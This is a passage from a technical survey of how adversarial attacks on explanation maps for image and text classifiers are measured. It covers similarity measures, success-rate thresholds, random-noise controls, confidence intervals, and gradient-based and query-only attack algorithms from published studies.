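The Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the same sum without the division by $d$, can also miss changes in ranking. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compares repeated runs of SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. On one set of credit data, the Euclidean distance exceeded its threshold in about 0% of the comparisons, while a distance based on the overlap of the top three features exceeded its threshold in 10–65%. Both thresholds came from a randomised baseline.

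The last measure is the shift of the centre of mass. For a map whose scores add up to one, the centre is the average position of the features, weighted by their scores. If the ten features are in a row, the centre moves from 3.63 to 4.34, a shift of 0.71 positions. Opposite movements cancel, so a map that highlights the middle of an image has the same centre as one that highlights two opposite edges. The measure also makes no sense for features without a position, such as age and income. Even so, Ghorbani and colleagues found that it corresponded best, of their three measures, to how different the maps looked.

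| Measure | Identical maps | Average if the second map's scores are shuffled | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 intersection | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Spearman | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Kendall | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Pearson | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| SSIM (one window, constants zero) | 1 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Mean squared error | 0 | 0.0072 | 0.0019 |
| Shift of the centre of mass | 0 | 1.9 | 0.71 |

By top-3 intersection, the attack succeeded completely, with less overlap than expected by chance. By the other measures, the two maps are much more alike than unrelated maps. Their Spearman correlation is above both 0.4 and 0.6, thresholds used in query-only tests.

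The right measure depends on what people do with the map. If a bank tells rejected applicants the three main reasons for the decision, top-3 intersection fits. In the example, the applicant would receive three entirely different reasons. If a doctor looks at the region a heatmap highlights, it hardly matters which exact pixels rank highest, so a measure that accounts for position fits better.

### From similarities to a success rate

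Let $s_i$ be the similarity between the two maps for input $i$. With a threshold $\tau$ and $n$ tested inputs, the success rate is

$$\text{rate}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n} \,\#\{\, i : s_i \le \tau \text{ and the changed input meets the constraints} \,\}.$$

Suppose an attack on ten images leaves top-1,000 intersections of 0.05, 0.12, 0.18, 0.22, 0.28, 0.31, 0.35, 0.45, 0.52 and 0.70. The success rate is 30% with a threshold of 0.2, 50% with 0.3 and 70% with 0.4. The average intersection, 0.32, needs no threshold, but it does not measure how many users would see a badly changed map. If all ten images had an intersection of 0.32, the average would be the same, but the success rate with a threshold of 0.3 would be zero. A catalogue of evaluation methods by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists some studies that report average distances and others that report success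 rates at preset thresholds. Converting between the two kinds of result requires the similarities for the individual inputs.

Burger and colleagues measured how much the criterion matters. They attacked LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. LIME does not use gradients, but its explanations are ranked lists of features, so the comparison of measures is still relevant. Each attack replaced words in short social media posts and kept the predicted class. These are the success rates for four of their nine measures, in batches of 50 attacks:

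| Similarity must fall to | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-biased overlap, with a mild emphasis on the top of the list | 0% | 0% | 7% | 28% |
| Jaccard index | 2% | 24% | 88% | 100% |
| Spearman's footrule | 14% | 38% | 83% | 100% |
| "Kendall", counting positions that differ | 95% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The Jaccard index divides the number of features that the two lists share by the number that appear in either list. Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each feature has moved. With the Jaccard index, raising the threshold from 30% to 60% increases the success rate from 2% to 100%. At a threshold of 50%, the success rate ranges from 7% to 100% depending on the measure. The measure also guided the search in these experiments, so part of this difference comes from the search finding different perturbations. But the measures give different results even for a fixed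 pair of explanations, with similarity ranging from 0.10 to 0.90 for one medical text.

Burger and colleagues conclude that Kendall's tau is too sensitive for this purpose. Much of that sensitivity comes from the formula they print, under which a single insertion near the top of a list can make nearly every position differ, so their result is a poor reason to reject the usual pair-counting version.

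To find out whether an attack changed an explanation map, a tester also has to compare the new map with the original one. Nur and Sadat (2024), in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, attacked a classifier's predictions, cutting its accuracy from 90% to 59% and 46%. They compared each map with an outline of the object in the image, and the root mean square error and the overlap hardly changed. They suspect that these measures are not sensitive enough. Another possible reason is that they compared the maps with the outline rather than with each other. If the original map covers the left half of an object and the new map covers the right half, both overlap equally well with the outline, although they share nothing.

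### The fooling success rate

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tune an image classifier so that its explanation maps become misleading while its accuracy hardly changes. For each validation image, they compute a number $t_i$ that measures how well the new map achieves the attacker's aim, with a different measure for each aim. The fooling success rate is the share of images for which $t_i$ lies in a preset interval.

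| Aim | $t_i$ | Interval for success |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight the frame of every image | Mean squared difference from a mask that is 1 on the frame and 0 inside | 0 to 0.2 |
| Lower the scores of the pixels that ranked highest | Absolute scores that these pixels still have | 0 to 0.3 |
| Move the centre of mass | Shift as a share of the image's diagonal | 0.1 to 1 |
| Swap the maps of two classes in images that show both | Spearman correlation with the other class's original map, minus the correlation with the class's own original map | 0.5 to 2 |

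Heo and colleagues argue that correlation alone cannot measure success. If the aim is to highlight the frame, a low correlation with the original map shows only that the map changed, not that the scores moved to the frame. Targeted attacks on the input have the same problem, so the tester has to measure how close the new map is to the chosen one.

Heo and colleagues set the intervals by hand. For each aim, they compared heatmaps from different stages of the fine-tuning with the values of $t_i$ and picked the value at which the fooling began to look successful. On 10,000 ImageNet images, the success rates for the first three aims ranged from 26.6% to 99.9% against the explanation method that the fine-tuning had targeted. For the swap of two classes, they used 200 images, and the rate on DenseNet121 was at most 4%. They blame this partly on a "conservative threshold", because the heatmaps did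 show some swapping. If the new map has a correlation of 0.6 with the other class's map and 0.2 with its own, the difference is 0.4, and the image counts as a failure, just as it would if nothing had changed. Publishing the distribution of $t_i$ would let readers tell near misses from maps that stayed the same.

### Random noise as a control

Some measures fall sharply under any small change of the input, so a tester needs to compare attacks with random perturbations of the same size. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly perturbed ImageNet images with $\varepsilon = 8$, on average less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The overall shape of the maps did not change substantially. A criterion of "less than 30% overlap" would therefore count many random perturbations as successful attacks. Their attacks reduced the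 overlap much further, so the random baseline does not refute their result, but random noise alone can produce a large part of the fall.

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, found much the same for integrated gradients on ImageNet, with an average top-1,000 intersection of 0.31 under random noise and 0.05 under attack. They also measured random noise on smaller images, where the result depends on the measure:

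| Images | Top-k intersection | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothes) | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Flowers | 0.82 | 0.96 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the average MNIST map would count as changed under Spearman correlation but unchanged under top-k intersection. On Fashion MNIST, the two results would be reversed. A threshold that random noise rarely reaches on one dataset may be far too easy to reach on another.

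The control should have the same budget and constraints as the attack. Its labels also need checking, because random noise can change the predicted class, although it is often assumed not to. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which proposes measuring robustness on inputs with similar outputs, reports that uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05 led to the wrong class in about 50% of the noisy images. Raising the limit to 0.06 increased this to 85%. A control that ignores the label would count those images as changed explanations. The control should also get as many attempts as the attack. If an attack keeps the best of 300 candidates, the tester should compare it with the best of 300 random perturbations that preserve the label, not with a single random draw.

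It is best to report the success rates of both the attack and random noise. An attack that succeeds on 85% of images is much more impressive if random noise succeeds on 5% than if it succeeds on 80%.

### Maps that shift by a few pixels

Kamath and colleagues argue that top-k intersection penalizes small local shifts too heavily. If every highlighted pixel moves by one position, the intersection can drop to zero, even though a viewer still sees the same region highlighted. Rank correlations and other measures that compare maps pixel by pixel have the same weakness.

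Their remedy is to count near misses. Let $N_w(S)$ be the set $S$ together with all pixels at most $w$ rows and $w$ columns away from a pixel in $S$. With $S_k$ and $T_k$ as before, they define two measures:

$$w\text{-LENS-prec@}k = \frac{|S_k \cap N_w(T_k)|}{k}, \qquad w\text{-LENS-recall@}k = \frac{|T_k \cap N_w(S_k)|}{k}.$$

The first is the share of the original top pixels that have a new top pixel nearby, and the second is the share of the new top pixels that have an original one nearby. With $w = 0$, both equal the top-k intersection. If the ten features from the example are in a row, both measures are 0 for $w = 0$, one third for $w = 1$ and 1 for $w = 3$. The same attack therefore counts as a complete success with no tolerance and as a complete failure with a tolerance of three positions. For rank correlations, they propose averaging each pixel with its neighbours before ranking.

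They also suggest changing which pixels the explanation highlights. An algorithm picks the highest-scored pixel, excludes its neighbourhood, and repeats this on the remaining pixels until it has $k$ of them. This spreads the selection over several parts of the image. These are their average results for integrated gradients, using the recall version of the measure and the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues.

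| Images and tolerance | Perturbation | Top-k intersection | With tolerance | Spread-out pixels, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 3 pixels | Attack | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| | Random | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Flowers, 2 pixels | Attack | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| | Random | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Fashion MNIST, 1 pixel | Attack | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| | Random | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

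On Fashion MNIST, the criticism looks justified. A tolerance of one pixel removes nearly all of the apparent damage and leaves almost no difference between the attack and random noise. On ImageNet, the tolerance makes the attack easier to distinguish from random noise. The noise mostly moved the top pixels by a few positions, so its value rises to 0.85, but under attack most of the new top pixels lie further from the old ones. The top-k measure therefore doesn't fully explain the fragility of ImageNet maps.

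Tolerance also raises the value expected by chance. If the top 1,000 pixels of two unrelated maps were scattered at random over a 227×227 image, a tolerance of three pixels would give a value of about 0.61. Real maps have clusters of high scores, which lowers this figure, but spreading the pixels out raises it. On the flower images, which have 16,384 pixels, the neighbourhoods of 1,000 spread-out pixels must cover at least about 55% of the image and can cover all of it. This probably explains why the last column shows almost the same value for the attack (0.95) as for random noise (0.97). Testers who use these measures should also calculate them for pairs of unrelated images.

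The attack in this table aimed to lower the ordinary top-k intersection. When Kamath and colleagues rewrote it to target the version with one-pixel tolerance, it became weaker by both measures. They take this as a sign that such attacks need fundamentally different ideas. The high values with tolerance may therefore partly reflect a weak attack.

As evidence that their measure fits human perception, they showed people flower images with two maps each, one from the original image and one from a perturbed copy. They report that 70% of the answers agreed with the tolerant measure and 30% with top-k intersection. But they counted an answer as agreeing with the tolerant measure if it said that both maps were similar and explained the image well, that both explained it well but were dissimilar, or that only the perturbed map explained it well. In the last two cases, the participants did see a difference.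 The 70% therefore shows that people often accepted the perturbed map as an explanation, which is weaker evidence than if they had seen no change. The survey was probably also small, since the exact figure, 70.37%, equals 19 out of 27. For random noise, 94% of the answers agreed with the tolerant measure, which better supports the claim that top-k intersection overstates the effect of noise.

### Which inputs the rate counts

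Even with a fixed criterion, the same results can produce several rates. Suppose a model classifies 800 of a tester's 1,000 images correctly, and the tester attacks only those 800. On 600 of them, the map changes enough to meet the criterion and the label stays the same. On another 120, both the map and the label change.

| Calculation | Rate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 600 / 1,000 | 60% | Share of all images, counting the 200 that the tester never attacked as failures |
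| 600 / 800 | 75% | Share of attacked images on which the attack met every constraint |
| 720 / 800 | 90% | Share of attacked images on which the map changed, whatever happened to the label |

The success rate is 75% for an attack that must keep the prediction unchanged. The 90% figure counts as successes 120 inputs whose predictions changed. Dropping these inputs would give 600/680, or 88%, which is also misleading because they are failed attacks. The 60% figure mixes the attack's success with the model's accuracy, so a less accurate model would appear to have more robust explanations.

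Ghorbani and colleagues sampled 512 correctly classified images, and their search returns only perturbed images that keep the predicted label. The attack requires only that the prediction stay the same, not that it be correct, so they could have included misclassified images too. Developers often consult explanations when a model has made a mistake. A tester interested in that use should also attack misclassified images and report the success rate on them separately.

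A rate from a sample also has sampling error. If an attack succeeds on a share $\hat p$ of $n$ randomly chosen inputs, the Wilson formula gives an approximate 95% interval for the rate in the whole population:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z \sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p (1 - \hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For 90 successes in 100 inputs, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%, so a second model with 84 successes in 100 might be no harder to attack. With 512 inputs and the same success rate, the interval is about 87% to 92%. The formula also works when no attack succeeds. Zero successes in 50 inputs are compatible with a true rate of up to 7%, and zero in 200 with a rate of up to 2%.

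The interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of inputs. It assumes that the tester drew them at random and counted each one once, since repeated attacks on the same image are not independent. It does not include the effect of a different threshold or a better search, either of which can change the rate by far more than a few percentage points.

### What a reported rate must state

- The model, the explanation method and its settings, including the baseline, the treatment of signs and colour channels, and how the tester scaled the maps.
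- The perturbation budget and the scale of the features.
- Whether only the label had to stay the same or also the model's outputs, and within what limits.
- The formula of the similarity measure, with $k$, the tolerance or any constants.
- The threshold, the reason for it, and whether the tester fixed it before seeing the results.
- The search algorithm, with its number of steps and restarts.
- The rate for random perturbations with the same budget, constraints and number of attempts.
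- The value of the measure for maps of unrelated inputs.
- The number of inputs sampled, excluded, attacked and successfully changed, with lost labels listed separately.
- How the tester chose the inputs, and the 95% interval.
- The similarity for each input, or a curve of the success rate against the threshold, so that readers can apply their own criterion.

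## Running an attack with the model's gradients

A tester who can compute the model's gradients can find the small change to the input that alters the explanation map fastest, make that change, and repeat. Ghorbani and colleagues described such a search in 2017 and published it at a conference in 2019. Many later white-box attacks are variants of it.

### The iterative attack

The search needs an objective $D$ that it can differentiate. The top-k intersection is a count, which stays constant under tiny changes and then jumps, so it cannot guide the search. Ghorbani and colleagues use three smoother objectives. With $x$ for the original input, $x'$ for the changed one and maps whose scores add up to one, they are:

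- **Top-k attack:** $D = -\sum_{i \in B} h_i(x')$, where $B$ contains the $k$ highest-scored features of the original map. Maximising $D$ takes score away from these features.
- **Centre-of-mass attack:** $D = \|C(x') - C(x)\|$, where $C$ is the average position of the pixels, weighted by their scores.
- **Target-region attack:** $D = \sum_{i \in A} h_i(x')$, where $A$ is a region that the attacker wants the map to highlight.

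In the ten-feature example above, the attack lowered the total score of the original top three features from 0.54 to 0.36, moved the centre by 0.71 positions, and raised the total for features 4 to 6 from 0.34 to 0.48. An objective can improve without changing the measure the tester reports. If the top three scores had fallen to 0.16, 0.15 and 0.15 while no other score rose above 0.14, the top-k objective would have improved, but the top-3 intersection would still be 1.

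Each iteration moves every feature by the same amount $\alpha$, up or down:

$$x^{(p)} = x^{(p-1)} + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla D(x^{(p-1)})\big).$$

Using the sign of the gradient suits a budget that limits each feature separately. To first order, a step $\delta$ raises $D$ by $\sum_i \delta_i \, \partial D/\partial x_i$. If each feature can move by at most $\alpha$, this sum is largest when every feature moves by the full $\alpha$ in the direction of its derivative's sign.

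After the step, the algorithm clips any feature that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. With $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a feature that keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit after 16 steps. In the remaining iterations, the search can reverse features whose derivatives have changed sign. A tester should also clip to the valid range of colour values and repeat the final check on the saved image, because saving rounds the half steps to whole numbers.

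The steps do not constrain the label, so the search may move into another class and come back. At the end, the algorithm returns the iterate with the largest $D$ among all those that keep the original label. If no iterate keeps it, the attack has failed.

At the start of the centre-of-mass attack, $C(x') = C(x)$, and the length of a vector has no derivative at zero, so the formula gives no direction for the first step. A small random first move solves this.

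### Why the search runs on a softplus copy

The plain gradient of a ReLU network is constant between the kinks, so the derivative of $D$ is zero and the search never leaves the original input. For gradient times input, the derivative includes only the part that comes from multiplying by the input and omits the gradient's jumps at the kinks. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a softplus when they compute the search direction.

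For example, suppose the top-1 attack on the earlier max function starts at (1.000, 0.990), with a step of 0.002, a budget of 0.006 and a softplus copy with $\beta = 100$. The search lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$ at every step.

| Step | Input | First feature's score, softplus copy | First feature's score, ReLU model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.000, 0.990) | 0.731 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.998, 0.992) | 0.646 | 1 |
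| 2 | (0.996, 0.994) | 0.550 | 1 |
| 3 | (0.994, 0.996) | 0.450 | 0 |

After two steps, the copy's map has changed a lot, but the actual model's map hasn't changed at all. After the third step, the actual model's map has swapped completely, while the copy's map has moved by only 0.28 in total. Measuring success on the copy would give the wrong answer in both cases.

The label, the outputs and the map all have to come from the original ReLU network. Ghorbani and colleagues report that images found by attacking the copy also work against the original. Evaluating every iterate on the original network is safest, since the best iterate on the copy may not be the best on the original. This requires computing one extra explanation map per step.

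The choice of $\beta$ involves a trade-off between a copy that differs noticeably from the model and one whose derivatives nearly vanish away from the kinks. Dombrowski and colleagues raise $\beta$ during the search from $\beta_0 = 10$ to $\beta_e = 100$:

$$\beta(t) = \beta_0 \left(\frac{\beta_e}{\beta_0}\right)^{t/T},$$

where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the total number of steps. Halfway through, $\beta$ is about 32. They found that this gave slightly better results but was not essential. For the network DenseNet-121 they went from 30 to 300, because at lower values the softplus map did not resemble the ReLU map. For layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), raising $\beta$ brought no speed-up, since the LRP rules do not explicitly depend on the second derivative of the ReLU.

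### The ImageNet test of 2017

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked 512 correctly classified ImageNet images on SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, with 300 iterations and $\alpha = 0.5$. For integrated gradients, they approximated the integral with 100 gradient evaluations, so attacking one image took 30,000 evaluations, plus the second derivatives, and attacking all 512 took more than 15 million evaluations.

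The attacks kept the label on every image and did not significantly change the model's confidence. The top-k and centre-of-mass attacks had similar effects on the top-1,000 intersection and the rank correlation, and both were far more effective than random shifts of the same size. The centre-of-mass attack changed the maps' appearance the most.

Ghorbani and colleagues plot these averages as curves against $\varepsilon$ but don't state the values for the attacks in the text. For a sense of scale, Kamath and colleagues later measured an average intersection of 0.05 for the top-k attack on integrated gradients.

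Integrated gradients were the hardest to attack, as measured by top-1,000 intersection, rank correlation and the shift of the centre. One likely reason is that the perturbation shrinks along the path towards the baseline, so it can push fewer points across a kink. But the attacks on all three methods ran for the same 300 iterations, so the result could partly reflect a less effective search on integrated gradients.

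The target-region attack has no average results, because someone has to choose a region for each image. Ghorbani and colleagues instead show examples, such as the truck whose map moves to the cloud above it. They outlined the cloud with an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. These examples show that the attack can work, but not how often it does.

### Reproducing a chosen map

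Dombrowski and colleagues published a more demanding attack in 2019. Their search tries to match a complete target map, pixel by pixel, and it includes the model's outputs in the objective instead of checking the label at the end. In their main experiments it minimises

$$10^{11}\,\text{MSE}\big(h(x'), h^t\big) + 10^{6}\,\text{MSE}\big(g(x'), g(x)\big),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error, $h^t$ the target map and $g$ the vector of class outputs. The search uses ordinary gradient descent, without the sign, and brings the pixels back into the valid range after each step. It ran for 1,500 steps for most methods and 500 for integrated gradients.

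The weights make up for the tiny squared differences between maps whose scores add up to one. A mean squared error of $10^{-10}$ between the maps contributes 10 to the objective. With 1,000 classes, the output term also reaches 10 when the output vector has moved a distance of about 0.1.

The weight $\gamma$ of the output term relative to the map term is therefore $10^{-5}$ when both terms are mean squared errors. When Dombrowski and colleagues held the scores before the softmax constant instead of the probabilities, they lowered the second weight, on the output term, from $10^6$ to 10. A published $\gamma$ produces a different attack if the maps and outputs are scaled differently. The search may change the predicted label if $\gamma$ is too small, and the map hardly changes if $\gamma$ is too large.

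They tested six explanation methods on VGG-16, with 100 randomly selected ImageNet images for each:

- plain gradients
- gradient times input
- integrated gradients
- LRP
- guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradient values to zero on the way back through the network
- pattern attribution, which multiplies the network's weights by learned patterns before backpropagating.

For each run they randomly drew two images and used the map of one as the target for the other.

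In the published plots, the similarity between the manipulated maps and their targets ranges from roughly 0.6 to 0.9 on the structural similarity index (SSIM) and from roughly 0.7 to 0.9 in Pearson correlation. In a second test with plain gradients on four networks, both measures range from roughly 0.4 to 0.8. The mean squared error is less informative because it was below one billionth even before the search began.

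No classification changed, though with 100 images per method, the true rate of changed labels could still be as high as about 4%. The median change in the vector of class outputs had a length on the order of 0.001. Even if all of that change fell on one class, that class's probability would move by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Dombrowski and colleagues' result is stronger on this point than that of Ghorbani and colleagues, who guaranteed only that the label would stay the same.

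It is weaker on the size of the perturbation, because the attack has no fixed budget. The plotted mean squared error between the original and changed images reaches roughly 0.00075, which corresponds to a typical change of 7 on the 0-to-255 scale. This is close to the per-pixel limit of $\varepsilon = 8$ that Ghorbani and colleagues used, but individual pixels could change by much more than 8.

### Attacks on smoothed explanations

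Dombrowski and colleagues also tried to undo the manipulation. They computed the maps of the manipulated images on a softplus version of the network and gradually lowered $\beta$. The correlation with the attacker's target fell, and the correlation with the original map rose. This happened for all six methods, and a $\beta$ of around one worked well. Their theorem on curvature predicts that a smaller $\beta$ makes maps more stable. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect as lowering $\beta$.

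That experiment tests only an attacker who doesn't know about the smoothing, so Dombrowski and colleagues also attacked the smoothed maps directly. They ran 100 targeted attacks on each of three versions of the gradient map: the original, one smoothed with $\beta = 0.8$, and one smoothed with SmoothGrad over 10 noisy copies. They did the same for LRP.

In most runs, the attack ended farther from the target when the map was smoothed, even though the perturbations were at least as large. SmoothGrad and the softplus version gave similar protection, but the softplus version needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy.

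Some of the apparent protection from smoothing the gradient map could come from a weaker attack. The attack on the smoothed map had 500 steps with a step size of 0.00025, whereas the attack on the original map had 1,500 steps with a step size of 0.001. The shorter search may still have been enough, because smoother objectives are often easier to optimise. The LRP and SmoothGrad comparisons are better evidence that smoothing helps. For LRP, the number of steps and the step size were the same with and without softplus smoothing, and the smoothed maps were still more resistant to the attack. The attack on SmoothGrad had 1,500 steps, as many as the attack on the original gradient map.

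All of these attacks targeted a particular map. A smoothed map that fails to match the target may still differ greatly from the original, and an untargeted attack would test that better.

The protection also depends on the kind of perturbation. Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) found in *On Smoothed Explanations* that smoothed explanations resist mainly additive attacks, which add a number to each pixel value. Attacks that combined additive changes with non-additive ones, such as slightly warping the image, could still manipulate them. A defence that holds against $x + \delta$ under a small per-pixel limit can therefore fail against a change that looks just as harmless to a person.

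### White-box attacks since 2024

Newer studies have repeated both kinds of attack on other models and data. In *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) used the targeted attack of Dombrowski and colleagues against integrated gradients, testing three networks on photographs of pets and flowers. They measured how closely the map after the attack matched the original map, rather than the target, and found an average SSIM between 0.35 and 0.48.

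They compared this with two variants of the method. Averaging integrated gradients over noisy images gave 0.52 to 0.69. Their own variant, which replaces the straight path from the baseline with a curved one through images that are realistic according to a generative model, gave 0.71 to 0.91. All three tests used an attack aimed at plain integrated gradients, so the higher values show only that images made to fool one method don't necessarily fool the others. Zaher and colleagues warn that new attacks could target their method.

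*Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to the top-$k$ attack. The new attack minimises the average score of the original top $k$ features plus a small penalty for moving away from the predicted class. Like the older algorithm, it keeps the best iterate that preserves the label, but it steps along the gradient itself rather than its sign and reduces the step size over time. It runs for 100 iterations with a budget of $\varepsilon = 2/255$, a quarter of the one in the examples from 2017. The researchers applied it to eight networks, three sets of medical images and ten explanation methods, with 100 images per method.

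On the four convolutional networks, the average SSIM with the original map was between 0.27 and 0.45 for plain gradients and between 0.62 and 0.93 for SmoothGrad. So plain gradients remained easy to change on other networks and with a smaller budget. It is unclear whether the new algorithm is stronger than the old one, because the models, images and budgets all differ.

Repetto and colleagues also introduce a measure that blurs both maps slightly before comparing how their scores are distributed. For ResNet50 on skin images, this measure gives similar values for plain gradients (0.75) and SmoothGrad (0.78), while SSIM gives 0.29 and 0.62. Much of the damage to plain gradients in this case therefore consists of scores moving between neighbouring pixels.

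Their results for everyday image damage raise a doubt about the SmoothGrad figures. On the same skin images and network, these were the average SSIM values for SmoothGrad:

| Change to the image | SSIM with the original map |
|---|---|
| Attack | 0.62 |
| Lower contrast | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 0.61 |
| Speckle noise | 0.61 |

The attack caused no larger a drop than a change of contrast did. That two such different changes had similar effects suggests that most of the drop has a common cause, probably SmoothGrad's own random noise. Running SmoothGrad twice on the same image would show how much of the drop is due to this noise rather than the attack.

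*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) extends this kind of attack to CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. The explanation maps show how similar each patch of the image is to a text, so they are not gradient-based explanations. The attack uses signed gradient steps and keeps only the largest pixel changes. It is a white-box attack as defined here because it needs the model's derivatives, although the paper calls it grey-box. The search needs only first derivatives because the maps themselves contain none.

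The attack's success varied widely by dataset. Babadi and Karimipour divide the number of patches that stay in the top $k$ by the number that are in the top $k$ in either map. On ImageNet, this ratio averaged 0.45 to 0.55 for three versions of CLIP, so roughly 62–71% of the top patches stayed in the top $k$. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, it averaged 0.73 to 0.87, or roughly 84–93%. They describe the manipulation as consistent across datasets, but the attack displaced few of the top patches on Flickr30k.

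### What average distances imply about a success rate

Ghorbani and colleagues (2017) show that attacks within a known budget can change the maps of ImageNet images far more than random noise does. Apart from the examples with a target region, their attacks do not show that an attacker can choose the resulting map. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) show that this is possible, at least when the target is the map of another image. They set no budget, however, so their result does not show how often this would work at $\varepsilon = 8$.

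Sarpong and Commey go further and summarise the two papers as showing that, for typical inputs, a small perturbation can change the map by an arbitrarily large amount. This is impossible for maps with non-negative scores that add up to one, because the Euclidean distance between two such maps is never more than $\sqrt{2}$. Even without this scaling, the change in a given ReLU network's gradient is bounded, because the network has a finite number of linear pieces and its gradient can therefore take only a finite number of values. Sarpong and Commey also include Grad-CAM among the methods covered, but neither paper attacked it.

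Neither paper reports a success rate under a fixed threshold, and nobody can calculate one exactly from an average. But an average does set limits. Suppose that every similarity lies between 0 and 1, that their average is $m$, and that all the changed images keep their labels. If an attack succeeds when the similarity is at most $\tau$, then

$$1 - \frac{m}{\tau} \;\le\; \text{success rate} \;\le\; \frac{1 - m}{1 - \tau}.$$

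The lower limit holds because every failed attack leaves a similarity above $\tau$, and too many of these would push the average above $m$. The upper limit holds because every success contributes at most $\tau$ to the average and every failure at most 1. With a threshold of 0.3, the limits for some of the averages above are:

| Result | Average similarity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k attack on integrated gradients, ImageNet (Kamath and colleagues) | 0.05 | at least 83% |
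| Random noise in the same test | 0.31 | at most 99% |
| Attack on CLIP, ImageNet, most affected version | 0.45 | at most 79% |
| Attack on CLIP, Flickr30k, least affected version | 0.87 | at most 19% |

An average close to 0 or 1 is a good indication of how often the random noise met the criterion. If the average is near the threshold, the noise could have met it on nearly all images or on very few.

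Knowing the standard deviation as well as the average narrows the possible range for the share of images below a given SSIM. For plain gradients on the skin images with ResNet50, Repetto and colleagues report an average SSIM of 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.09. If this is the spread across images, Cantelli's inequality implies that the SSIM fell below 0.5 on at least 84% of them. For SmoothGrad, with an average of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.14, the same inequality implies that the SSIM was 0.5 or lower on at most 58%.

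Dombrowski and colleagues show the similarity to the target in box plots, which contain more information than an average. The plots mark the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles, so if a tester sets the success threshold at the 10th percentile, 90% of the attacks succeed. Judging by the approximate range of the plots for VGG-16, nearly all of the 600 attacks would succeed with an SSIM threshold of 0.5, and few or none with 0.95. To choose a threshold in between, a tester would need to know how similar the original maps were to their targets before the attack.

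## Testing with queries alone and estimating how common misleading inputs are

A tester who cannot compute a model's derivatives can still run a query-only attack, using each answer to choose the next image. Many online services allow only queries, and queries are also the only option when an explanation method has no useful derivatives. A tester can also submit random nearby images instead of searching, to estimate how often an explanation map changes by accident.

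### Searching without derivatives

An evolution strategy replaces the derivative with statistics. It draws random images around the current one, computes a loss for each, and moves the current image towards the better ones. Let $\hat{x}$ be the current image, $u_1, \dots, u_\lambda$ random Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and $z_k = \hat{x} + \sigma u_k$ the noisy copies. With a loss $L$ that the search wants to make small and a step size $\eta$, the update is

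$$\hat{x} \;\leftarrow\; \hat{x} - \frac{\eta}{\lambda \sigma} \sum_{k=1}^{\lambda} L(z_k)\, u_k.$$

The sum, divided by $\lambda\sigma$, estimates the gradient of the average loss over all the images that the noise could produce.

Because of this averaging, the search needs no softplus copy. In the max example at (1.00, 0.99), with a noise level of $\sigma = 0.01$, about 24% of the noisy copies of the input land beyond the kink and produce the swapped map. These copies tend to have a lower $x_1$ and a higher $x_2$, so the update moves the input in that direction. With $\sigma = 0.001$, fewer than one copy in a trillion crosses the kink, so the search gets no information about which way to move.

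Measuring every partial derivative separately would take about 150,000 queries for a single step on a 224×224 colour image, because the image has about that many features. An evolution strategy uses far fewer queries per step, but its estimate of the direction is very noisy.

Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, use an evolution strategy for a targeted attack, which they call AttaXAI. It works as follows:

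1. Pick two random images and compute the map of the second one, which becomes the target $h^t$.
2. Draw noisy copies of the first image, $x$.
3. Query the model for the class outputs $g(z_k)$ and the map $h(z_k)$ of each copy.
4. Compute the loss, a weighted sum of the map error and the output error, as in the white-box attack of Dombrowski and colleagues.
5. Update the image and the noise level $\sigma$, reduce the step size slightly, and repeat from step 2 until the search has used 50,000 queries.

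On ImageNet the weights are also the same as in that attack. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the weight of the map error is $10^7$ instead of $10^{11}$.

Vitrack Tamam and colleagues attacked 100 image pairs for each combination of model and explanation method. They used VGG16 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, VGG16 and MobileNet on CIFAR-100, and five methods: plain gradients, gradient times input, guided backpropagation, LRP and DeepLIFT. The predicted label never changed. These are the average losses:

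| Model and data | Error from target map, 10,000 queries | Error from target map, 50,000 queries | Output loss, 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
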